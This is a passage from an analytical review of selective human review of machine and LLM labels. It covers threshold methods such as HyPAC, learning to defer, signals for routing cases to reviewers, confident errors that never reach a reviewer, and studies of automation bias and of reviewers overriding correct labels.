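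Muric and Minton also applied the method to their own software for deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. They estimated an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3% of pairs under review. They had no true labels for these records, so they calculated the F1 from the software's confidence scores, assuming the scores were perfectly calibrated. They present the result only as a demonstration that the procedure runs on real data.

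Their other main assumption is that reviewers are always right, so in their framework more review can never make the labels worse. Review by the fallible reviewer above, however, makes the result worse for every letter that scores more than 0.29. An operator who uses the framework should therefore add measured reviewer error rates to it before widening the band. Muric and Minton describe this extension as straightforward but leave it to later work.

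### Thresholds with an error guarantee

One way to avoid relying on calibration is to measure how many errors each pair of thresholds makes on labelled cases. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, do this for a system with three labellers: a fast LLM, a slower LLM that reasons at length before answering, and a human expert. Each case gets an uncertainty value between 0 and 1. The fast model labels cases up to the first threshold, the reasoning model labels those between the first and the second, and the expert labels the rest. The algorithm chooses the thresholds in four steps:

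1. Draw a calibration sample of m cases and run both models on it. Ask the expert to label each case with a fixed probability, which was 0.9 in the experiments.
2. For every pair of thresholds on a grid, work out which labels the pair would have produced and what share would have been wrong. Each error counts as 1/0.9 errors, to make up for the cases the expert did not label.
3. Add a safety margin to get an upper confidence bound on the error rate. For 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 × s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the weighted errors.
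4. Discard every pair whose bound is above the permitted error rate, and use the cheapest remaining pair on new cases.

Suppose the limit is 5% and the expert has labelled all 500 cases in a calibration sample. A pair that makes 15 errors has an error rate of 3% and a margin of about 1.3 points, so it passes with a bound of 4.3%. A pair that makes 20 errors has a rate of 4%, but its bound is 5.4%, so it fails.

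Zeng and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 95%, the true average error of the chosen thresholds is within the limit. They say the guarantee requires no assumptions about the data's distribution, but the margin in step 3 relies on an approximation that is good only for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality is valid for any sample size, but with 500 cases it would add a margin of 5.5 points, so no pair of thresholds could pass a 5% limit even if it made no errors. Zeng and colleagues also offer tighter alternatives.

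A subtler weakness is that when an algorithm tries hundreds of pairs of thresholds, one may pass by luck. Zeng and colleagues argue that they need no correction for this because raising a threshold can never lower the error rate. But that does not rank all pairs, since one pair may have a higher first threshold and a lower second threshold than another. The argument also assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, which is not always true in practice. Checking the chosen pair on a second labelled sample would resolve the question with little extra work.

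On MATH-500, a benchmark of mathematics problems, HyPAC cut the labelling cost by 78.51% compared with sending every problem to the expert. Its average error over 100 repetitions was 4.00%, below the 5% limit. CoAnnotating, an earlier method that routes cases by uncertainty without guaranteeing a limit on error, exceeded 5% on all three benchmarks where the researchers compared the two. HyPAC's savings ranged from 46% on logic puzzles to 86% on programming problems.

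These savings are measured in tokens, the units of text that a model generates. The researchers counted each expert label as 32,768 tokens, the maximum length of a model's answer. The 78.51% saving therefore implies that at most about 21% of the problems went to the expert, but it does not estimate wages saved. It also excludes the expert labels in the calibration sample. The benchmark's answer key supplied all the expert labels, so in effect no experts took part.

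An office that sorts people's letters may need more than this guarantee, which limits the average error over all cases but not the error in any single category. If 0.5% of cases are positive, a machine that labels every case negative has an error rate of 0.5%, which meets a 5% limit without any human review. An office that cares about the positive cases would have to limit the share of them that are missed, and would need a calibration sample with enough positives to test that limit.

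The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration sample, so a new application form or a wave of redundancies could suddenly invalidate it. It further assumes that human labels are correct. If people read 20% of the cases and get 5% of those wrong, they add one percentage point of error that the calculation leaves out. Their mistakes in the calibration sample also distort the choice of thresholds.

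### Learning to defer

A review band selects cases where the classifier's confidence is low, but the reviewer may be no more accurate on those cases. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of blurred scans and 90% of sharp ones, while a radiologist is right on 65% and 99%. A review band would send the blurred scans to the radiologist, who is slightly worse at them than the classifier, and leave the sharp scans to the classifier, even though the radiologist would cut the error rate on those from 10% to 1%.

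Learning-to-defer methods model where the person errs as well as where the classifier does. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors carry the same penalty and review carries none, the best rule is to hand a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring always carries the same penalty.

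Mozannar and Sontag object to estimating the two probabilities separately and comparing them, because the classifier then doesn't adapt to the expert's strengths. They describe a dataset with two groups, in which the expert labels the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier fitted to both groups may do badly on both. If the expert handles the larger group, the same classifier can specialise in the smaller one and do well there.

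Their method treats "defer" as one more category beside the real ones. The system gives every category, including "defer", a share of a total of 1, and training minimises

−log(share of the true category) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

When the expert was wrong about a training case, the second term disappears, so the system can improve only by learning the right label. When the expert was right, the system can also improve by learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training this way leads to the best rule. They tested the method on everyday images, offensive language and chest X-rays, using simulated experts for the X-rays.

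The method needs the content of each training case, the reviewer's decision on it, and a true label from another source. If the reviewer's own decisions are used as the true labels, the reviewer will appear to be right every time, and the system will learn to defer every case. A hospital may be able to get independent labels from biopsies, but a team that moderates online posts usually has only other people's opinions to use as labels.

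Training data costs even more when there are several experts. As DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, standard training needs every expert's decision on every case. Their method consults at most one expert per case and reaches similar accuracy with less than 40% of the usual consultations. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) extend deferral to also choose what additional information the expert should receive.

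A doctor may know something about a patient that is missing from the record, and this may be the reason for asking the doctor. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that a system without that information can estimate only the doctor's average performance over patients with similar records, however much data it has. It will keep some cases that the doctor would have got right, and defer others where the doctor has no advantage. They add that the more expert the person is, the more finely the system has to model that expertise, until it may be able to do the task without the person.

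For most organisations, a review band with measured reviewer error rates is probably more practical than learning to defer. Learning to defer is worth the trouble when reviewers' errors follow a stable pattern and later events show which decisions were correct. A system that has learned one reviewer's weaknesses will need new data when that reviewer leaves.

### What to route by

A conventional classifier gives a score with every label. An LLM may not, so designers have tried other signals: the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, a confidence rating requested in the prompt, disagreement with another model, and predictions from a separate program trained to spot likely errors.

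In the HyPAC experiments, word probabilities were more reliable than stated confidence. When Zeng and colleagues divided the MATH-500 problems between the reasoning model and the expert, routing by word probabilities saved 67% of the cost, compared with 17% for stated confidence. On a general-knowledge test, routing by stated confidence cost 6% more than using the expert alone.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) compares the other signals most directly. The researchers used a small LLM, Ministral, to label discussions between programmers as toxic or not, and compared its labels with human ones on 898 discussions. To find its errors, they built a detector using a Random Forest, a conventional statistical classifier. The LLM also rated each discussion from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as rising tension, subtle criticism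 and signs of agreement, and the detector learned which combinations of ratings tended to go with a wrong label. The counts below follow from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| Signal | Discussions flagged | Errors among them | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence below 9 out of 10 | 15 | 6 | 36 |
| Disagreement with a second LLM | 87 | 4 | 74 |
| Separate error detector | 80 | 54 | 24 |

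The detector caught 69% of the errors, compared with 14% for stated confidence and 5% for disagreement. These percentages somewhat overstate the detector's advantage over stated confidence, because asking for a confidence rating required a different prompt, and with that prompt the LLM made 42 errors instead of 78. After review, 24 errors remained with the detector and 36 with stated confidence, but the detector required five times as many reviews. Still, stated confidence was nearly useless for finding errors, since the LLM gave high confidence ratings even when it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues suspect that harsh but harmless remarks about code look too much like real hostility.

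Choosing the discussions where the two models disagreed caught fewer errors than choosing at random, which would have caught about 10%. With only two possible labels, one model must be wrong whenever they disagree, and in 83 of the 87 disagreements it was the second. Both models made the same mistake on 74 discussions. Adding a second model helps only if it is accurate enough and makes different mistakes from the first.

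Stated confidence did much better at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of deciding whether a picture could serve as a product's main image, which meant satisfying 11 rules at once. The model used was right on 68.0% of 1,405 images when it answered directly and 69.3% when it reasoned first. Sending the 20.0% of images with the lowest stated confidence to people raised accuracy to 82.0%. The researchers' own router, which learned from human labels when each mode tended to fail, reached 82.8% with people reviewing 21.7% of images.

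That difference is well within the margin of error. If the machine would have been wrong on half of the extra images that people read, the extra reading explains the whole gain. The learned router had a clearer advantage in computing, where it saved 66.2% of the reasoning tokens and the confidence method saved 55.2%. Both accuracy figures count every human review as correct, so real accuracy would be lower.

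*A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement among three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on 2,770 pieces of computer code. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed, unless two of them agreed with enough confidence. When the question was whether the code was JavaScript, unanimous labels were 99.1% accurate and no cases needed review. The accuracy of unanimous labels fell to 95.2% for recognising web development and 91.5% for choosing among five kinds of it. For code that fitted none of the five and needed a new category, unanimous labels were 83.6% accurate, and 67% of cases went to people. The figures for this last task need some caution, because the overall accuracy is given as 85.5%, but the accuracies of its parts would give about 92%. All three models have since been replaced, and newer ones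 would presumably do better.

No signal works best for every task. Stated confidence worked on furniture pictures and failed on programmers' arguments, although both studies used fairly small models. An organisation can find out which signal works on its own cases by labelling a random sample and counting how many of the machine's errors each signal would have flagged for review. The share of errors caught is more informative here than the accuracy of the finished labels.

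### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Every method of selective review leaves some errors among the cases that no person reads, and accepting those errors is often the right decision. Suppose that 80,000 of the benefits office's 100,000 letters score below 0.005, and that 80 of those 80,000 are positive. Reading all 80,000 would cost $400,000 and prevent $80,000 of harm. The office would be right to keep the machine's labels for these letters, although it would miss 16% of the 500 positives.

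The dangerous errors are the ones that can't be found from the scores. Suppose 1,000 of these letters come from people whose circumstances were absent from the classifier's training data, and these letters include 40 of the 80 positives. Reading them would cost $5,000 and prevent $40,000 of harm. But the scores don't distinguish them from the other 79,000, so the office has no reason to select them for review. The same people may also be harmed every time they write.

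Hiring more reviewers is a slow way to catch the classifier's most confident mistakes. Review starts with cases scored near the middle and extends outwards as the budget grows, so these mistakes are the last to reach a person. Programmes that let software clear the lowest-scoring mammograms without a radiologist have the same problem.

Confident errors were common in all three studies of routing signals. At Wayfair, the model's reasoning and direct-answer modes were both wrong on 294 of the 1,405 images. The learned router sent 155 of these to people. The other 139 were handled automatically and made up about 13% of all images handled that way. Using the reasoning mode more often would not have corrected them, and among the images that the router sent to people, reasoning was less accurate than answering directly, at 34% against 40%. In Yuan and colleagues' hardest task, about one unanimous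 label in six was wrong, and none of these errors could reach a reviewer under a rule that sent only disagreements.

Rahman and colleagues provide the best evidence of how a detector performs in full use, because they also checked cases it had not flagged. Of 124,757 discussions, the detector flagged 1,874 (1.5%), and two reviewers changed the labels on 169 of them, nearly all from non-toxic to toxic. The researchers then read 5,000 unflagged discussions, found 11 errors, and used these to estimate that about 129 errors remained in the whole collection. By that estimate, the detector and reviewers together caught 57% of the errors, compared with 69% for the detector in the original test. The reviewers could see the LLM's label and explanation, which may have led them to accept some wrong labels.

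The detector's precision fell much further. In the test, 68% of the discussions it flagged had a wrong label, but in use only 9% did. Most of this drop occurred because the LLM's errors were rarer in use. It mislabeled almost 9% of the test discussions but only about 0.2% of the new ones. Anyone planning the review from the test figures would have expected about 1,270 corrections, but there were only 169.

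Rahman and colleagues estimate that 99.90% of the finished labels were correct. Labeling every discussion non-toxic would have been about 99.2% accurate, because fewer than 1% were toxic. The sample suggests that around 100 toxic discussions were still labeled non-toxic, but that estimate is based on four errors, and the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 260. These missed cases are a small flaw in a study of how programmers argue, but they would be unacceptable if each discussion were a report of a child at risk.

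Selective review can also hide errors over time. Lyu and colleagues propose retraining their router on the cases that reviewers have labelled, which is an efficient way to improve it on hard cases. But those labels come only from cases the router had already flagged as uncertain. If the system learns only from them, it gets no feedback on its confident errors, and an operator who measures accuracy on the reviewed cases will not see those errors either.

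One partial solution is to send some cases to people regardless of their score. At Wayfair, the two modes were never both wrong on objective rules, such as whether a person appeared in the picture, but they were both wrong 17% of the time on whether the product was the main focus. An organisation that knows which questions produce such errors can send those questions to a person. It can do the same for cases from a new form, a new region or a group that had a high error rate in an earlier test.

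This works only for weaknesses people already know about. To find the others, people must label a random sample of the cases the machine classified with high confidence. They can also use these labels to train an error detector to recognize high-confidence mistakes, which it cannot learn to do from low-confidence cases alone.

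## What reviewers do once they have seen the machine's label

A wrong label stays wrong unless the reviewer notices the mistake and corrects it. Reviewers also change labels that were right, so review improves a set of labels only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

### When review improves on the machine

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its labels wrong. A reviewer puts right a share c of the wrong labels and spoils a share s of the correct ones. Review reduces the number of errors when

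e × c > (1 − e) × s

which is the same as e > s/(c + s). A reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong labels and spoils 3% of correct ones lowers the error rate only if the machine is wrong on more than 4.8% of cases. The table gives the result when that reviewer checks 1,000 labels from each of three machines.

| Wrong labels before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong labels after review |
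|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| 50 | 30 | 29 | 49 |
| 10 | 6 | 30 | 34 |

The reviewer is equally good each time. But the most accurate machine produces only ten wrong labels to correct and 990 correct ones that the reviewer might wrongly change, so review more than triples the errors. Even so, correcting six missed cancers may be worth 30 needless follow-up scans.

A reviewer who accepts every label leaves the machine's error rate unchanged, so automation bias makes review useless but not harmful compared with using the machine alone. Reviewers can make the results worse than the machine's only by overriding correct labels. Automation bias can still do harm compared with having a person work unaided, because that person might have classified the case correctly.

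The reviewer's rates will probably change as the machine improves. A reviewer who checks 200 labels a day from a machine that is wrong 1% of the time sees about two errors a day, and could approve everything and still be right on the other 198. It is hard to stay alert under those conditions, though it is less clear how quickly attention fades. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten suggestions to check, and varied whether the first three were all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how well the workers checked the other seven, but ten suggestions are far fewer than a reviewer would check in a working day.

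### Accepting wrong labels

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement, whoever made the suggestion. Researchers can separate it from automation bias by showing people the same wrong answer and varying only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with 1,339 Greek teachers, who checked a suggested mark for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The fair mark was 8 out of 10 for some teachers and 2 for the others, but the suggested mark was always 5. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

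A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three marks out. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers were 1.4 marks out on average if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 of a mark, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, they found no difference, although that estimate was imprecise.

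Teachers left much of the error in place whether they were told a human or an AI had made it, and the AI label added a smaller amount to the error that remained. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the remaining gap may come from teachers' own marking habits. The paper's explanation for the AI effect, that teachers saw a harsh AI as more competent, is less convincing. Teachers answered the questions about competence after giving their mark, and on average they rated the human marker as more able.

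Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included such training. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20).

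The advice was optional, but about 70% of physicians in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Since half of the first group's advice was sound, the loss on the three faulty cases was probably about twice the average loss. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone. It also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

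Experience seems to partly protect reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82% and 46% of the time.

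A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British readers judged 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study is small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, but it has the unaided comparison that Qazi and colleagues' trial lacks.

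Whether people catch an error depends partly on how much they must understand to see it. Beck and colleagues asked workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, with mistakes like those that LLMs make. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions counted. An office that tests its reviewers with obvious slips will therefore overestimate how many errors of judgement they catch.

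The effort of rejecting a suggestion also matters. Workers who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not help. Workers who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

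Reviewers may not learn from results that a label is wrong, because acting on it can produce evidence that seems to support it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had classed as highly or weakly responsive to a drug. The classification was worthless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their class. The physicians saw each result immediately but still generally trusted the classification. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

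Suppose a physician treats 28 of the 30 patients the AI labels "highly responsive" and 18 of the 30 others. On average, 20 patients recover in the first group and 15 in the second, so the AI appears to be right, although the physician's choices produced the difference. For the same reason, a benefits office that investigates flagged claimants more thoroughly would find more fraud among them, even if the flags were random.

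### Overriding correct labels

Reviewers who distrust a machine can do more damage than those who trust it too much. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

People also make changes when they have no basis for them. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. For each block of five pupils, participants chose to receive estimates from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers told them that the two sources were equally accurate, with average errors of 15 to 20 percentile points. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged.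 Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions.

But the participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them less. This was true whether the estimate came from the model or a person. The participants had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model used, and nobody told them how earlier predictions had turned out. If a pupil did far worse than those facts suggested, a person reading them would probably predict the result no better than the model. A reviewer in this position can sign off on the estimate or give a second opinion, but has little chance of spotting the machine's worst mistakes.

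A reviewer who knows something extra still has to combine it correctly with the machine's output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists did better when they received contextual information about patients, but no better on average when they received AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. If a radiologist and a machine both respond to the same shadow on an X-ray, a radiologist who counts the machine's matching prediction as a full second piece of evidence will be too confident.

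### Better than the person, worse than the machine

The same data can support opposite conclusions about review, depending on whether the final labels are compared with the person's initial labels or the machine's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw the answers of CORA, an LLM system that cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts below are derived from the paper's figures for the 736 decisions.

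| Starting point | Errors at the start | Corrected | Introduced | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 215 | 110 | 23 | 128 |
| CORA alone | 92 | 31 | 67 | 128 |

CORA was a clear improvement for a hospital where physicians would otherwise work alone, but the same experiment is discouraging for one considering whether physicians should check CORA's answers. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 cases where it was right. In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the correct one on the screen. With a machine this accurate, not taking good advice led to more errors than accepting bad advice.

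The largest review of such experiments found the same pattern across many tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

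Results varied widely between experiments. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as in classification, the loss was 0.27. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19, but it could have been due to chance. The result depended more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

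Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people working with the AI were right 69% of the time. Out of 1,000 reviews, the AI alone would get 270 wrong and the pair 310. In recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%, so the pair would make 100 errors in 1,000 compared with the AI's 270. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

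Comparison with the better of the two is demanding. An organisation must test both to know which is better, and in a small experiment the apparent winner may be ahead partly by chance. The studies also leave out tasks that neither a person nor a machine could do alone. This comparison is still the right one for anyone who could realistically use either. Comparison with people alone is more relevant where the law or the users would not accept a machine's unchecked decision.

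As models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and the results of the two comparisons will differ more. In the experiments where the AI alone did better than people alone, the combination beat people alone by 0.74, more than the overall average. A developer who reports only that doctors do better with the software than without it will therefore report larger gains over time, even if the doctors' changes are making the software's answers worse.

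Trials of LLMs in medicine mostly fit this prediction. Sánchez describes one in which physicians scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help. They confirmed a correct diagnosis in 82.2% of these and corrected a wrong one in another 9.1%. The model therefore helped the pathologists, but its own prediction was wrong in only 2.3% of cases, so they still seem to have been less accurate than the model alone.

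These results are a weaker argument for removing the doctor than they appear, because outside a trial a doctor may know things about the patient that the machine does not. A doctor with that knowledge is more likely to correct more errors than they introduce.

### Reference labels that copy the machine

Review causes a different problem when people produce the reference labels for a test. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 online annotators. In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and decided which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", applied to each. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by an LLM, either GPT-4 or Llama.

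Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 91 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though part of the increase may come from an extra question that asked them to rate the suggestions. The suggestions strongly influenced the labels. On average, 40% of GPT-4's labels for an excerpt matched the majority's choices when annotators worked unaided, compared with 81% to 87% when they had seen the suggestions, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

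Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's answers were the same in both tests, so the improvement came entirely from differences in the human labels. When people are asked to confirm a classifier's output, how often they agree with it therefore reflects its influence on them as well as its accuracy.

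Agreement among the annotators became misleading too. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions highlighted in advance, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and the labels all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38%. Researchers normally treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, but here all five had seen the same suggestion. Annotators also found more excerpts in which somebody had based a vaccine decision on data, 19 with GPT-4's suggestions compared with four without them.

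The experiment does not prove that the assisted labels were worse. The themes were open to interpretation, unaided annotators often disagreed, and GPT-4's suggestions may have helped people notice things they had overlooked. Experts might also have been less influenced by the suggestions than the online workers were. But labels that people made under the model's influence cannot be used to test whether the model is right.

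### Whether experiments exaggerate the problem

Many of these findings come from artificial tasks in which researchers planted the errors and participants' mistakes harmed nobody. Sánchez argues that Dratsch and colleagues' study shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening, because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have.

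That objection is right about the total harm. If inexperienced readers fail on 80% of wrong suggestions, these failures affect 24% of all cases when the machine's error rate is 30%, but only 4% when it is 5%. However, readers would not necessarily catch a larger share of the more accurate machine's errors. People who see an error in every third or fourth case have more reason to be alert than people who see one a week.

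Planting errors frequently also makes reviewers look better compared with the machine, because they have more mistakes to correct. At the rates for the very experienced readers in that study, reviewing 100 mammograms would correct about 14 errors and introduce about 12 if the machine were wrong on 30. If it were wrong on five and the readers behaved the same way, they would correct about two errors and introduce about 17. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, and few offices would buy a machine with that error rate. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 43%, so the workers' actual accuracy of 66% to 68% made review look useful.

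Studies without planted errors give a milder picture of automation bias. CORA's mistakes were not planted, and physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. They had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, which may have helped. They kept their correct answer far more often when they judged that none of CORA's sources supported what it had written (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (eight of 23). The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the sources experimentally. Even so, these physicians examined the evidence rather than simply deferring to the machine, and relevant-looking evidence for a wrong answer misled many of them.

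Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also saw genuine LLM output, and they followed it closely. Planted errors therefore cannot be the only reason that suggestions influence reviewers, although they probably make that influence look harmful more often than it is.

Evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) reports that people using RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. These figures suggest automation bias but don't establish it, because the agreement rate covers all prisoners. If the software rates most of them as low risk, staff could agree with nearly all of its labels and still question many of the high-risk ones. The 3.2% of labels that staff overrode could be all of the machine's errors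 or a random selection. To find out, somebody has to establish the right answer for a random sample of cases.

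## Ways of running the review that have been tested

Organisations can change when reviewers see the machine's label, what they see beside it and what they learn afterwards. Such a change should help reviewers correct more wrong labels without leading them to change many more correct labels to wrong ones. Most tests so far have measured overall accuracy or agreement with the machine, which makes these two effects hard to separate.

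### Judging before seeing the machine's label

If seeing the machine's label first pulls a reviewer's judgement towards it, an obvious remedy is to have the reviewer record their own label before seeing the machine's, and then let them change it.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The sounds came in four blocks of ten. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but its labels were right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. Half the participants saw the AI's label before they listened, and the other half saw it only after they had listened and given their own label.

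Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where every AI label was wrong, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. The researchers also paired each sound in that block with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, which may have affected the result.

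The accuracy of the physicians' first labels did not fall significantly from block to block. Once the AI became unreliable, their final labels were less accurate than the first ones they replaced. As the AI got worse, the physicians became less confident in their first labels, and this happened before their trust in the AI fell. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly.

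The main evidence against showing the AI's answer first comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. They called participants deferential if all their correct answers were on images that the AI had also got right. Among the public, the share of deferential people was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians who also saw an explanation written by an LLM, the share was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that physicians need to form their own view first to catch the AI's errors.

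The accuracy figures do not support such a strong conclusion, because final accuracy was about the same in either order for both the public and physicians. The measure of deference is also a poor one for physicians, because their unaided first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still get both of two images wrong 78% of the time, and each physician saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. Many physicians could therefore count as deferential because the images were hard.

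In a third trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked on difficult written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient. Judging first took 688 seconds a case, and seeing the AI's opinion first took 631. After the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the procedure, judging first took 723 seconds, about 15% longer than seeing the AI first.

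The studies differ in how good the AI was and in what they counted. Everett and colleagues' AI scored 87% alone, so seeing its opinion early usually meant seeing good advice, whereas the heart-sound AI ended up wrong every time. Xu and colleagues' AI-first participants also looked at each image again with the AI's answer hidden, so they had a chance to reconsider, unlike the heart-sound physicians. The number of people who always follow the AI can also fall without accuracy improving, if those who stop following it make as many mistakes of their own.

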